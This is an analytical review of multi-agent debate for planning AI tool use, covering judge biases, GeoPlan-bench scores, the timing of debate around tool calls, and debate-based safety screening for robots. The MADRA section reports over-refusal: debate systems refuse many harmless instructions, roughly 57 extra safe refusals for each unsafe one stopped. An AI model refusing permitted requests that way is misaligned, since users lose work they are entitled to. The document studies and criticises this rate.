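A judge that is more capable than the debaters can raise accuracy simply by knowing more. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) had GPT-5-mini score each debater's argument on eight criteria, including logical structure, evidence and the handling of counterarguments. An answer won if it had the highest average score in each of two rounds. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. With three copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, this method scored 67.2% on exam questions, the best result of any way of ending the debate. But Bilgin and colleagues found no general advantage across models and numbers of debaters. Li and colleagues' judge is GPT-4o-mini, the same model as their debaters, so it adds no knowledge and probably has the same weaknesses.

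Judges also respond to features of an answer unrelated to its quality. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong models used as judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time, but are biased by the order of the answers and favour longer answers and their own.

Newer measurements suggest that answer order matters less than it used to. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on 400 examples from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Position bias was at most 0.04, while style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Two Google models and Llama preferred longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), Claude slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). All five still chose the complete version of an answer over an incomplete one in 88% to 100% of cases.

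That last result is encouraging for cases where a plan stops too early, as debater 3's does, though it comes from ordinary prose answers. A longer list of tools can look more thorough, so a judge that prefers long answers might choose a plan like EarthAgent's overlong one for Miramar Beach, or add unneeded tools when it writes its own.

Confident wording can also mislead the judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for this by rewriting wrong answers in assertive language and right answers in hesitant language. In other tests, it adds made-up citations to wrong answers, gives them professional formatting, or tells the judge what the majority thinks. A debate history can contain all of these cues. If debater 1 writes that the plan is definitely complete and debater 3 writes that clouds might possibly be a problem, the judge should rely on the description of `segment_water`, which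 requires a masked image. Ko and colleagues' experiments suggest that some models would instead follow the majority or claims of expertise.

The format of Li and colleagues' prompt may make these problems worse. *Judging the Judges* reports that, on the LLMBar benchmark for testing judges, reasoning step by step before the verdict was the best single remedy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues' judge has to return its list with no other text, so a model like GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason privately first, can't use this remedy. Swapping the order of the answers, a more obvious remedy, made three of the five models perform significantly worse on misleading examples.

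Clear criteria also help the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. Their verdicts became substantially more consistent when they wrote criteria once per question and used them for every pair. For tool plans, the criteria could be the questions a good critic would ask, such as whether each tool gets the input it needs.

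A judge's scores are useful only if right answers tend to get better scores. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure this but so far reports only a related result. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated what score an essay deserved, one making a case and the other criticising it. GPT-5-mini then rated their reasoning, and the paper compares those ratings with the probabilities GPT-4o-mini had assigned to its own words.

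The average correlation was 0.335 for the debater making the case and 0.177 for the critic. The probabilities were also tested on how well they separated responses with serious failures, such as invented evidence, from the rest, and scored 0.804 and 0.634 respectively, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are probably too high, because they are the best of many confidence measures the study tried. They show that a debater's confidence is somewhat related to how good its reasoning looks to a judge, especially when it isn't criticising another debater. The planned experiments are meant to test whether reasoning that looks good leads to the right answer. Until then, the thirty disagreements in Lin and colleagues' breakdown are more direct evidence, and DeepSeek-V3 did hardly better than chance on them.

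### Judges that check the plan

Li and colleagues' judge can use only its prompt and what the model learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that gather evidence before they decide. The survey writes an ordinary judge as $\hat{y} = J_{\text{LLM}}(x, C)$, where *x* is the thing to judge, *C* is the supplied context and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. At each step *t*, a judge that gathers evidence uses the information it has so far, $s_t$, to choose a check $a_t$, such as a search, a test run of some code or a look at a file. It combines $s_t$, $a_t$ and the result $o_t$ into $s_{t+1}$, and gives its verdict after the last step. A fixed series of checks also counts under the survey's definition, but several judges that each give an overall score and then vote do not.

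For the flood plans, such a judge could make several useful checks:

- It could look up every tool name in the catalogue, which would have caught the invented names in Li and colleagues' six plans. Ordinary code can do this without a model.
- It could compare each tool's required input with the output of the earlier steps. Because `segment_water` requires a masked image, this would expose the missing `mask_clouds`.
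- It could download the later image and measure the cloud cover. On a cloudless day, debater 1's plan might give the right answer even without masking.

Simply running debater 1's plan would be less informative, because the missing cloud masking causes no error message.

It is still uncertain how much such checks help. You et al. compared five judges of this kind on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same answer as people do, which it can do without finding any missing evidence. Checking can add little cost when the evidence is already on record. In experiments by Lee et al., looking up steps in the eight attempts added 5.7% to the cost of producing them, compared with 3.7% for reading only the final answers and 41% for summarising every attempt. A judge that downloads satellite images would also add the cost of new tool calls.

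## Debate against single-agent planners on GeoPlan-bench

In November 2025, Li and colleagues published the most direct test of debate for choosing tools, along with their debate procedure. Three debaters and a judge planned 996 remote-sensing tasks from GeoPlan-bench, a benchmark built for the test. Five other planners worked on the same tasks with the same tool catalogue, and all six used GPT-4o-mini. Nobody ran the tools, so the scores measure only the planned lists of tools, not the results of using them. Debate clearly scored higher than the single-agent planners, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from debating.

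### Tasks and reference trajectories

Li and colleagues built each task by choosing a reference trajectory first and then writing a question for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the tool catalogue and a sub-domain, such as disaster management, and produced a graph with arrows from each tool to the tools that depend on it. A path from a starting tool to a final one became a reference trajectory. GPT-4o-mini then generated arguments for each tool on the path and wrote a one-sentence question that the path would answer.

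This produced 1,907 tasks. Filters removed near-duplicates, 306 tasks that fell outside their sub-domain and 241 whose paths didn't match the intended difficulty, leaving 1,244 in seven sub-domains. One of the planners, AFlow, learned from 248 of these, and the other 996 formed the test set. *Bidirectional Semantic Complementary Tool Retrieval for Remote Sensing Agents* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same benchmark, reports that the references average 10.67 tools, with a maximum of 20.

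Working backwards ensures that every question has an answer, but that answer may not be the only one or even a good one. The prompt for writing questions forbids any mention of data sources, methods or tools, so a planner often can't infer the details of the path from the question. For example, `crop_image` appears in 10 of the 20 references that Li and colleagues print. The download tool already takes a region as a parameter, so a planner could reasonably omit the cropping, as the debate did in all ten cases.

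Some reference trajectories don't lead to an answer to the task's question. In one task, the question is which neighbourhoods in Manhattan have the worst access to public green space. The reference steps are to search the web, recommend a satellite, download imagery and extract the image's metadata, and none of them measures green space. The debate's plan includes `evaluate_green_space_distribution` and `analyze_population_density`, which are much closer to what the question requires. But the plan shares no tools with the reference, so its recall and precision on this task are both zero.

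### How the benchmark scores a plan

The main scores depend on *key tools*, the ones that a language model considers indispensable. Let $G$ be the set of tools in the reference and $P$ the set in the plan. A model picks the key tools $G_{\text{key}}$ from the reference and, in a separate call, the key tools $P_{\text{key}}$ from the plan. Then

$$\text{Recall}_{\text{key}} = \frac{|G_{\text{key}} \cap P|}{|G_{\text{key}}|}, \qquad \text{Precision}_{\text{key}} = \frac{|P_{\text{key}} \cap G|}{|P_{\text{key}}|}.$$

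F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, $2PR/(P+R)$, so a plan needs both to be high to score well. None of these scores depends on the order of the tools.

Adding tools to a plan can raise recall but never lower it, because recall counts the reference's key tools wherever they appear in the plan. Precision counts only the tools that the model picks as essential, and the prompt instructs the model to leave out optional and redundant ones. If the model picks four tools as essential and three of them are in the reference, precision is 0.75. Adding five pointless tools doesn't change that score if the model leaves them out. An extra tool lowers precision only when the model picks it as essential and it isn't in the reference.

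*Path similarity* does consider order and length. It is based on the cheapest way to turn the plan into the reference by inserting, deleting and substituting tools:

$$\text{PathSimilarity} = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}},$$

where $D$ is the total cost of the edits. Inserting or deleting tool *v* costs

$$1 + \frac{C_D(v) + \alpha\, C_P(v)}{2}.$$

$C_D$ and $C_P$ measure how central the tool is in a graph of all the benchmark's solutions. $C_D$ counts the tools that directly depend on it, and $C_P$ is its PageRank, which also gives weight to indirect connections. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much PageRank matters. The penalty for omitting `crop_image` is 1.504, the highest of any tool, while the penalty for omitting `recommend_satellite_platforms` is 1.016. The penalty for substituting one tool for another is 1 minus the similarity of their names and descriptions.

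Li and colleagues describe $D_{\max}$ only as a value that keeps scores from becoming negative, but their published scores are consistent with it being 1.5 times the number of tools in the longer list. For the question about diseased crops near Los Angeles, Plan-and-Execute listed 2 of the reference's 11 tools, which would make $D_{\max}$ 1.5 × 11 = 16.5. The published figures give a total penalty of 11.58 for the nine missing tools, and 1 − 11.58/16.5 gives the published score of 0.298.

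This scoring penalises a wrong tool much less than a missing or surplus one. The penalty for a substitution is normally at most 1, so a plan of the right length scores at least 0.33 even if every tool is wrong, and much more if the wrong tools have similar descriptions. In one task, the planner must find out how urbanised the area around downtown Los Angeles is. AFlow's plan replaces `assess_urbanization_level`, the tool that answers this question, with `statistical_analysis`, and still scores 0.97.

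For the last score, a language model compares two planners' lists for the same question and declares a winner or a tie. Six planners make 15 such pairs per task. The results feed into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which planner A's expected score against planner B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual score and $K$ sets the size of the step.

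The judge's four criteria all concern completeness, such as whether important steps are missing and whether the solution is comprehensive. None penalises unnecessary steps. The judge's prompt doesn't include the tool catalogue, so the judge can't check for invented tools. The prompt also has a slot for each planner's name, so the judge may have known which plan came from a system called EarthAgent.

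### The overall results

EarthAgent, Li and colleagues' system, follows the usual workflow for satellite images. One call picks a specialist for the subject, such as agriculture or disaster response. A second picks one to three specialists in image analysis, and a third picks one or two for obtaining and preparing data. Each specialist has its own tools, and the final plan starts with the data specialists and ends with the subject specialist.

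AFlow's search for a good series of prompts cost about $44. The series it found uses six calls per task to draft a plan, refine it, check it for missing tools, select among the versions, enforce some fixed rules and format the list.

| Planner | Key-tool recall | Key-tool precision | F1 | Path similarity | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 980.87 |
| ReAct | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 962.57 |
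| Plan-and-Execute | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 973.52 |
| AFlow | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 992.60 |
| Debate | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1030.59 |
| EarthAgent | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1068.27 |

Debate beat all three single-agent planners on every measure. Its F1 of 0.57 is 0.15 above chain-of-thought's and 0.14 above Plan-and-Execute's. A gap of 0.15 is far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues give no error bars, but scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the standard error of a difference between two averages over 996 tasks is at most about 0.022.

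Most of the improvement is in recall. Compared with chain-of-thought, debate raised recall from 0.40 to 0.62 but precision only from 0.51 to 0.57. Its precision was just 0.02 higher than Plan-and-Execute's. Debate found many more of the essential tools in the reference, but the tools that looked essential in its own plans were only slightly more likely to be in the reference. AFlow, which has rigid rules, had higher precision and path similarity than debate but much lower recall.

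The Elo gap between debate and chain-of-thought is 49.72 points, which gives

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-49.72/400}} \approx 0.571.$$

Debate's expected score in a head-to-head comparison would therefore be about 57%, counting ties as half, and about 45% against EarthAgent. These figures may understate the differences, because Li and colleagues don't give $K$ or say whether ratings carry over from one task to the next. If ratings reset for each task, each planner's rating is based on only five comparisons, too few for the ratings to spread out.

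### Difficulty and sub-domain

Debate might be expected to help most on long tasks, where there are more steps to forget. The scores don't show this.

| Difficulty | F1, chain-of-thought | F1, debate | F1, EarthAgent | Path similarity, chain-of-thought | Path similarity, debate | Path similarity, EarthAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
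| Complex | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Debate beats chain-of-thought by 0.14 or 0.15 in F1 at every difficulty level. Its recall falls from 0.67 on simple tasks to 0.56 on complex ones. EarthAgent's path similarity rises with difficulty, partly because it tends to write long lists, which suit long references.

Debate had a higher F1 than chain-of-thought in all 21 groups of tasks (seven sub-domains at three levels each). The gap ranged from 0.03 on simple disaster tasks to 0.22 on simple defence tasks. On the simple disaster tasks, debate raised recall from 0.54 to 0.71 but lowered precision from 0.61 to 0.54, so the extra tools it selected offset most of the gain in recall.

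Debate also beat EarthAgent in five groups:

| Sub-domain and difficulty | F1, debate | F1, EarthAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Earth science and resource exploration, simple | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Earth science and resource exploration, medium | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Earth science and resource exploration, complex | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Environmental monitoring and climate change, simple | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Environmental monitoring and climate change, complex | 0.66 | 0.61 |

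Gaps of this size could easily be due to chance, since each group averages 47 tasks. Still, debate led at all three levels of complexity in earth science, where EarthAgent's recall was unusually low on medium and complex tasks. EarthAgent's structure may fit geology less well than farming or city planning. AFlow beat debate on simple and complex agricultural tasks, so a fixed workflow can also do better when the tasks follow a routine.

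Debate's F1 fell less than EarthAgent's or chain-of-thought's on tasks with rarely used tools. Li and colleagues identified the 20 tools that appear least often in the references. Debate's F1 fell from 0.57 on tasks with none of these tools to 0.53 on the 68 tasks with one. EarthAgent's fell from 0.64 to 0.57, and chain-of-thought's from 0.43 to 0.34. The reason may be that at least one of three drafts is more likely than a single plan to mention a rarely used tool, but 68 tasks are too few to be sure.

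### What debate adds to the plans

The tools each planner called most often suggest where the extra recall came from. Across the 996 tasks, chain-of-thought called `web_search` 1,030 times and `download_satellite_imagery` only 289 times. Debate called the download tool 643 times and the geometric, atmospheric and cloud corrections more than 300 times each, so it was much more likely to use satellite images for questions about the ground.

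AFlow includes the download and all three corrections in almost every plan, yet its recall is only 0.39, so these routine steps can't be the whole explanation. The key tools must often be analysis tools, and debate found more of those too. On simple earth-science tasks, AFlow's recall was 0.19 and debate's was 0.73.

Li and colleagues print the reference and every planner's complete tool list for twenty tasks, so readers can compare the plans without relying on a model to choose the key tools. They picked these tasks as the best or worst cases for one of the systems. Excluding the five chosen because debate did best leaves 15 tasks, whose references contain 117 tools in total. Debate's plans include 59 of these tools (50%), and chain-of-thought's include 39 (33%). Debate's lists are longer (122 entries compared with 96), but a larger share of their entries match the reference (48% compared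 with 41%), so padding alone doesn't explain debate's higher recall in this small sample.

The exception is the five tasks chosen because EarthAgent did badly on them, each with only four tools in the reference. Debate and chain-of-thought each found 6 of the 20 reference tools, but debate used 33 entries, five more than chain-of-thought. Debate seems to help little when a short plan is enough.

### Two published cases

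One question asks for the statistically significant trend in coastal erosion between latitudes 34°N and 35°N during 2023. The reference has twelve tools.

| Reference tool | In debate's plan |
|---|---|
| `recommend_satellite_platforms` | no |
| `download_satellite_imagery` | yes |
| `geometric_correction` | yes |
| `atmospheric_correction` | yes |
| `cloud_mask_removal` | yes |
| `crop_image` | no |
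| `segment_water_bodies` | no |
| `calculate_time_difference` | no |
| `assess_coastal_erosion` | yes |
| `statistical_analysis` | yes |
| `format_data` | no |
| `generate_analysis_reports` | no |

Debate recovered six of the twelve. It also added `classify_land_cover` and `temporal_analysis`, an invented tool. Chain-of-thought recovered two and had no step that obtained or analysed an image. Most of debate's omissions are minor because the plan still includes steps to get imagery, prepare it, measure the erosion and analyse the result. The missing calculation of the time between images is more serious, since a trend needs a time scale, though `temporal_analysis` may have been meant to provide one.

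AFlow recovered seven of the twelve tools. Its plan leaves out `assess_coastal_erosion` and so never measures erosion, but it scored 0.72 on path similarity, the benchmark's structural score, compared with 0.66 for debate. EarthAgent did best, with eight of the tools and a score of 0.90. EarthAgent and chain-of-thought also listed `linear_regression`, a natural choice for finding a trend, but the reference doesn't include it.

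Debate had the opposite problem on a task about Miramar Beach in California, which asks how much land the coastal bluffs lost between the start of 2023 and 1 October. The reference has four tools: `get_current_time`, `calculate_time_difference`, `assess_coastal_erosion` and `generate_analysis_reports`. Debate listed seven, with a download, three corrections and a land-cover classification before `assess_coastal_erosion` and a statistical analysis after it. The imagery steps are unnecessary by the reference's standard, though the erosion tool does need images. The land-cover classification is harder to defend because no later step needs it.

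Debate scored 0.54 on path similarity for this plan. ReAct scored 0.75 with four tools, none of which is in the reference. ReAct's plan downloads imagery, corrects the imagery's geometry, classifies land cover and reads a database, but it never measures erosion. Any seven-tool plan needs at least three deletions to match a four-tool reference, which limits its score to about 0.71. A plan with all four correct tools and three extra ones would therefore score lower than ReAct's plan.

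### Whether debating caused the gain

On GeoPlan-bench, a debate of ten calls gave better lists than one call with a chain-of-thought prompt. Anyone deciding whether to build a debate would learn more from a comparison with other ways of using ten calls, but Li and colleagues didn't sample ten plans from any of the single-agent planners.

Merging three drafts without any discussion might score about as well as the debate. Three independent drafts, each with chain-of-thought's recall of 40%, could together include 50% to 78% of the key tools, and debate's recall of 62% is within that range. Merging would also add mistaken tools, but only those that look essential would lower precision.

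Some evidence in the experiment suggests that extra calls alone aren't enough. AFlow made six calls per plan, and its F1 of 0.44 was barely above chain-of-thought's. ReAct used three prompts per step, for the thought, the action and the imagined result, so even a four-tool plan took more calls than a debate. Its F1 was the lowest of all. But neither planner pooled independent drafts. AFlow's rules force the same few tools into every plan, and ReAct extends a single plan one step at a time.

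*Choosing Before Acting* (2026) includes the kind of control missing here. It tests a method for picking the next tool call from several candidates, and gives competing planners that also compare candidates the same budget for generating them. The equivalent on GeoPlan-bench would be to have a single agent write ten plans and then pool them, vote on each tool, or pick the best plan.

The experiment also can't show how much each part of the debate contributed, because no run removed the critique rounds or the judge. Having the judge read only the three opening drafts would take four calls instead of ten and might work just as well. The opening prompt could also account for part of the gain, because it asks for a written plan before the list of tools and the chain-of-thought prompt doesn't. One debater's opening draft would be the natural baseline, but Li and colleagues don't report its score.

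The comparison with ReAct is the least informative because the ReAct agent had to make up its tools' results. Its prompts also tell it to stop once it has enough information, so it may stop too early if the results it makes up are helpful.

EarthAgent's results suggest that splitting work among agents matters less than knowing the domain. When Li and colleagues removed its three-layer structure on a sample of 70 tasks, F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.39, about the level of the single-agent planners. Debate has no such knowledge built in and still reached 0.57 on the full test, a respectable result for a general method. But someone who knows the usual workflow in a field will probably gain more by writing it into the system than by adding debaters.

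### Whether the scores measure good planning

Using one reference per task understates every planner's performance. Wang and colleagues note that GeoPlan-bench checks only one of what may be several valid orders and cannot assess the end result. The errors may partly cancel out in a comparison, since all the planners are scored against the same references, but not if the references favour a particular style, such as long plans that begin with several corrections.

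The references show some sign of such a style. In nine of the ten tasks printed as the best cases for debate or AFlow, the reference starts with the same four preparation steps, and in the tenth it has the same steps with a crop in between. A planner that adopts this routine will score better whether or not the task needs it. Debate uses it more often than the single-agent planners do, which raises its score on most tasks and lowers it on short ones like Miramar Beach.

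Li and colleagues tested debate only with GPT-4o-mini, so it's also unclear how the results would change with a better model. They ran EarthAgent on the 70 tasks with nine models, and its F1 stayed between 0.58 and 0.64. GPT-5 scored 0.64, only 0.02 above GPT-4o-mini. They take this as evidence that EarthAgent's planning ability comes mostly from its structure. Another possible reason is that plans are compared with a single, somewhat arbitrary reference, so a better plan may not score much higher. ReAct's scores varied much more between models.

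Results from another kind of test suggest that planning depends heavily on the choice of model. *PSE* (2026) divides tool use into planning, selecting a tool and executing the call, and gives one stage at a time to a weaker model. With weaker planning, the success rate fell from 0.29 to 0.15, a relative drop of 48.3%, compared with 20.7% for selection and 27.6% for execution. A current model working alone may therefore avoid many of the omissions that debate repaired in GPT-4o-mini's plans, leaving less for debate to add. But better models might also write better criticism when they debate, so the net effect is hard to predict. The same study found that Claude Haiku with domain guidance beat the larger Claude Opus without it, which is consistent with EarthAgent's lead over debate.

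### Later results on the benchmark

In August 2026 a new system did much better than either debate or EarthAgent. *GeoForge* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from its earlier tasks without changing the underlying model. It keeps three kinds of notes: a graph of workflows that records which tools followed which, short corrections for particular situations, and a general procedure for each type of task. For a new task, it narrows down the catalogue, retrieves the relevant notes and then plans in a ReAct loop.

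| Planner | Key-tool recall | Key-tool precision | F1 | Path similarity | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1030.59 |
| EarthAgent | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1068.27 |
| GeoEvolver | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1057.40 |
| GeoForge | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1100.65 |

GeoEvolver is another agent that learns from experience. It has a higher F1 and Elo rating than debate but much lower path similarity, so which planner is better can depend on the measure.

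The debate row is identical to the one from 2025, down to the second decimal of the Elo rating. Xiao and colleagues must have copied it, because a new set of comparisons would almost certainly have changed the rating. In the Elo system, one planner gains the points that the other loses in a comparison, so adding two strong planners to the pool should have lowered the ratings of those already in it. GeoForge's rating of 1100.65 is therefore hard to compare with debate's 1030.59.

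GeoForge's perfect recall also needs explanation. A recall of 1.00, rounded to two decimals, means that the plans missed on average less than one key tool in 200, on a benchmark where some references are as odd as the one for Manhattan's green space. Very long plans could achieve this, and so could notes that reflected patterns specific to the benchmark. The results table doesn't report how long the plans were or which model produced them, so GeoForge's lead over a GPT-4o-mini debate may come partly from a better model.

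Xiao and colleagues tested the notes separately on Earth-Bench, where the agent runs its tools. Removing the workflow graph reduced the share of required tools the agent called from 85.89% to 75.69%, and its accuracy from 74.33% to 67.02%. This supports the idea that stored workflows improve planning, at least when an agent can also learn from real results.

Other recent work on remote-sensing agents does not use debate. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on GeoPlan-bench as a single agent that breaks the question into subtasks and searches the catalogue for each one. It called 64.6% of all the tools in the references. This figure can't be compared with debate's recall of 0.62, because that recall counts only key tools and the single agent also drew on tool sequences from the 248 training tasks. On other benchmarks, *RSure-Agent* (2026) compares its agent, which runs on the open-weight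 model Kimi K2.6, with six earlier remote-sensing agents, none of which uses debate. The only published results for debate on GeoPlan-bench still appear to be those from GPT-4o-mini, with none from a 2026 model.

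## Debate on tasks where the tools are run

GeoPlan-bench tests only plans. When an agent also runs its tools, a debate can happen before any tool runs, before each call, or after several complete runs. The timing determines what evidence the debaters have and how much damage a wrong call can do before a debater objects to it.

### When to hold the debate

Before any tool runs, the debaters have only the question, the tool catalogue and what the model learned in training. On the flood task, they can argue that clouds might spoil the later image, but they can't check whether there were any. Li and colleagues' debaters are in this position. A single debate covers the whole plan, and correcting a mistake at this point requires no work beyond the debate itself.

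A debate before each call can also use the results of earlier calls. Once the agent has run `mask_clouds`, the debaters can see how much of the later image is missing and might decide to download another. But the program has to hold a new debate for every call.

When the debate takes place after several runs, each debater has already carried out its own plan, so the flood debaters would compare three finished maps. If one map shows a road as flooded and another shows it as dry, they can look for the step that caused the difference, such as a skipped cloud mask. Debating at this stage gives them the most evidence, but it is too late to prevent any of the tool calls.

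| Timing | Evidence | Model calls on the flood task |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tool runs | The question and the catalogue | 10 |
| Before each of the six calls | The same, plus all results so far | 60 |
| After three complete runs | Three full records with results | At least 25 |

These counts assume three debaters, two critique rounds and a judge. The last row replaces the opening round with three runs of at least six calls each.

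The flood tools only read and process data, so a wrong call wastes a little time and the agent can try again. Other tools change something outside the program. An agent that sends a road-closure notice to the wrong district can send a correction but can't take the notice back, and three complete runs would send three notices. Debating finished runs therefore works best when the tools only read data, or when each run has its own disposable copy of the environment.

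Whether to debate an irreversible call depends on the stakes. Suppose the call is wrong with probability *p* before a debate and *q* after it, a wrong call costs *L*, and the debate costs *C*. The debate is worthwhile if

$$(p - q)L > C.$$

If a debate costs 10 cents and lowers the error rate from 5% to 3%, it saves money when a wrong call costs more than $5. A wrong flight booking could cost that much, but a wrong web search would not. A program could reserve debate for calls with serious consequences and use a single reviewer, like the one Ta and colleagues tested, or no reviewer for the rest.

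### Debating whether a task is safe

Debating before acting suits household robots, since a wrong action can start a fire. *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) uses a debate to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, before the robot makes a plan. Three debaters read the instruction, and each labels it safe or unsafe and gives a reason. A *critical agent* then scores each answer out of 100, with up to 30 points each for logic, for recognising the real hazards and for not inventing details, and up to 10 for clarity. The debaters read one another's answers, scores and comments, then revise their own answers. The debate stops as soon as all three agree, and a majority vote settles any disagreement left after the last round. Only instructions that the group considers safe reach the planner.

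The debaters agreed on 62% of instructions before any discussion, 77% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. Stopping as soon as they agree therefore saves a lot of computation, but if all three make the same mistake at the start, none of them challenges it.

The main comparison is with a single agent that has a safety prompt. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each system refused.

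| Model | Unsafe, no safety prompt | Unsafe, safety prompt | Unsafe, debate | Safe, no safety prompt | Safe, safety prompt | Safe, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 92.9 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.4 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 55.6 | 88.9 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.3 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 1.5 | 45.6 | 28.2 |

With all eight models in the study, debate refused fewer safe instructions than the safety prompt did, and at least as many unsafe ones. But it still refused many harmless requests compared with using no safety prompt. If one instruction in a hundred is unsafe, at these rates debate with GPT-4o would refuse about 57 additional safe instructions for every additional unsafe one it stops. The real figure is probably lower, because the tests include safe instructions written to resemble dangerous ones, such as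 microwaving a ceramic bowl instead of a metal one. Whether even 57 refusals would be acceptable depends on the harm prevented, since they might be justified to prevent a fire but not a broken mug.

Wang and colleagues report that the critical agent improved performance by about 5%. Without it, refusal rates fluctuated from round to round and debaters tended to follow the majority. They also argue that a strong critical agent can make up for weak debaters, but their results are mixed, and the best critical agent seems to depend on the debaters. One team refused 93.5% of unsafe instructions and 12.2% of safe ones with GPT-3.5 as the critical agent, and 92.0% and 29.5% with the newer GPT-4o-mini. Another team refused 85.5% of unsafe instructions with GPT-4o-mini and 67.5% with GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o-mini did only slightly worse on safe ones.

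In a published example, the instruction is to microwave an egg. One debater calls this normal cooking, and the other two warn that the egg could explode. The critical agent gives the first debater 48 points and the others 79 and 91, and the first debater then changes its answer. The group reaches the right decision, but a vote on the opening answers would have reached it too. In the next round, the critical agent adds wrongly, reporting a total of 74.3 for an answer whose four scores add up to 83. Having ordinary code add up the scores would be safer.

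An average debate takes 10 to 15 seconds and costs about five cents with GPT-4o. The delay is reasonable before a robot begins a task, but long if it comes before each movement.

### Debating every action

In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *TUMIX*, tested debate before every action. Their agents have interchangeable parts for memory, reasoning and self-correction, so the researchers could replace ReAct with debate and change nothing else. In the debate version, three copies of a model discuss the next action for three rounds and then vote, without a judge.

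The main test was DeliveryBench, a simulated city where the agent works as a courier. It chooses orders, collects and delivers food, and has to keep its electric scooter charged. A bad decision changes what the agent can do next, for example by leaving it with a flat battery far from a charger. The table gives profit in dollars per simulated hour, averaged over three runs, with the same basic memory throughout.

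| Model | ReAct | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-Solve | Debate | Cost of debate relative to ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.39 | 34.74 | 41.29 | 31.12 | 2.6 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.53 | 30.35 | 19.52 | 29.32 | 4.2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning mode on | 26.97 | 20.70 | 20.76 | 28.76 | 2.7 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning mode off | 9.49 | 22.98 | 10.43 | 25.57 | 2.0 times |
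| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mode on | 12.64 | 12.62 | 20.91 | 23.98 | 3.2 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mode off | 10.30 | 5.67 | 3.56 | 17.45 | 2.6 times |

Debate did best in all four Qwen rows but not with GPT-5 or Gemini. Its largest gains over ReAct were with the small Qwen model and with the large one when its reasoning mode was off. This suggests that debate partly substitutes for reasoning that stronger models already do. With the large model's reasoning mode off, plain chain-of-thought recovered most of the gain using about half as much compute as debate.

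Three runs is a small sample, and the results vary a lot. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, earned $28.89 with no reasoning method and $18.57 with ReAct, so a gap of a few dollars is weak evidence of a real difference.

For GPT-5, better memory helped far more than debate. With ReAct and a memory that stores lessons from earlier steps, GPT-5 earned $55.19 an hour at less than half of debate's total cost. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, debate and memory worked well together. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, a memory that keeps a short set of notes, the model earned $30.01 using debate and $14.95 using ReAct.

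Debate can't make up for debaters that are bad at the task. The two smallest Qwen models, with 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, lost money with debate, as they did with nearly every other method. Qwen3-4B lost $3.20 an hour with debate and $3.07 without it. After reinforcement learning on deliveries, the same model earned $7.87 an hour with debate and $5.80 without it.

Chen and colleagues also describe two debates. In one, the courier has no orders, and two debaters want to view the list of available orders. The third notices that the agent has already done this and proposes accepting an order worth $8.51. The other two agree in the next round. An immediate vote would have wasted a step on viewing the list again. The majority changed its answer for a good reason, which is the reverse of conformity.

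In the other debate, the courier is late with a delivery. One debater wants to leave the food at the door and two want to hand it to the customer. After reading the proposals, one of the three suggests knocking as a compromise, and eventually they all agree. Debate can therefore produce an action that nobody initially proposed, though the example doesn't show that knocking was better than the alternatives.

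The tests in the other environments had only seven to ten tasks each, too few to support firm conclusions. GPT-5 mini solved six of ten grid-world puzzles with debate and four with ReAct. On seven household tasks, it solved none with debate and at least one with ReAct.

### Running tools between rounds

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They aimed to give every design the same prompts, tools and amount of computation.

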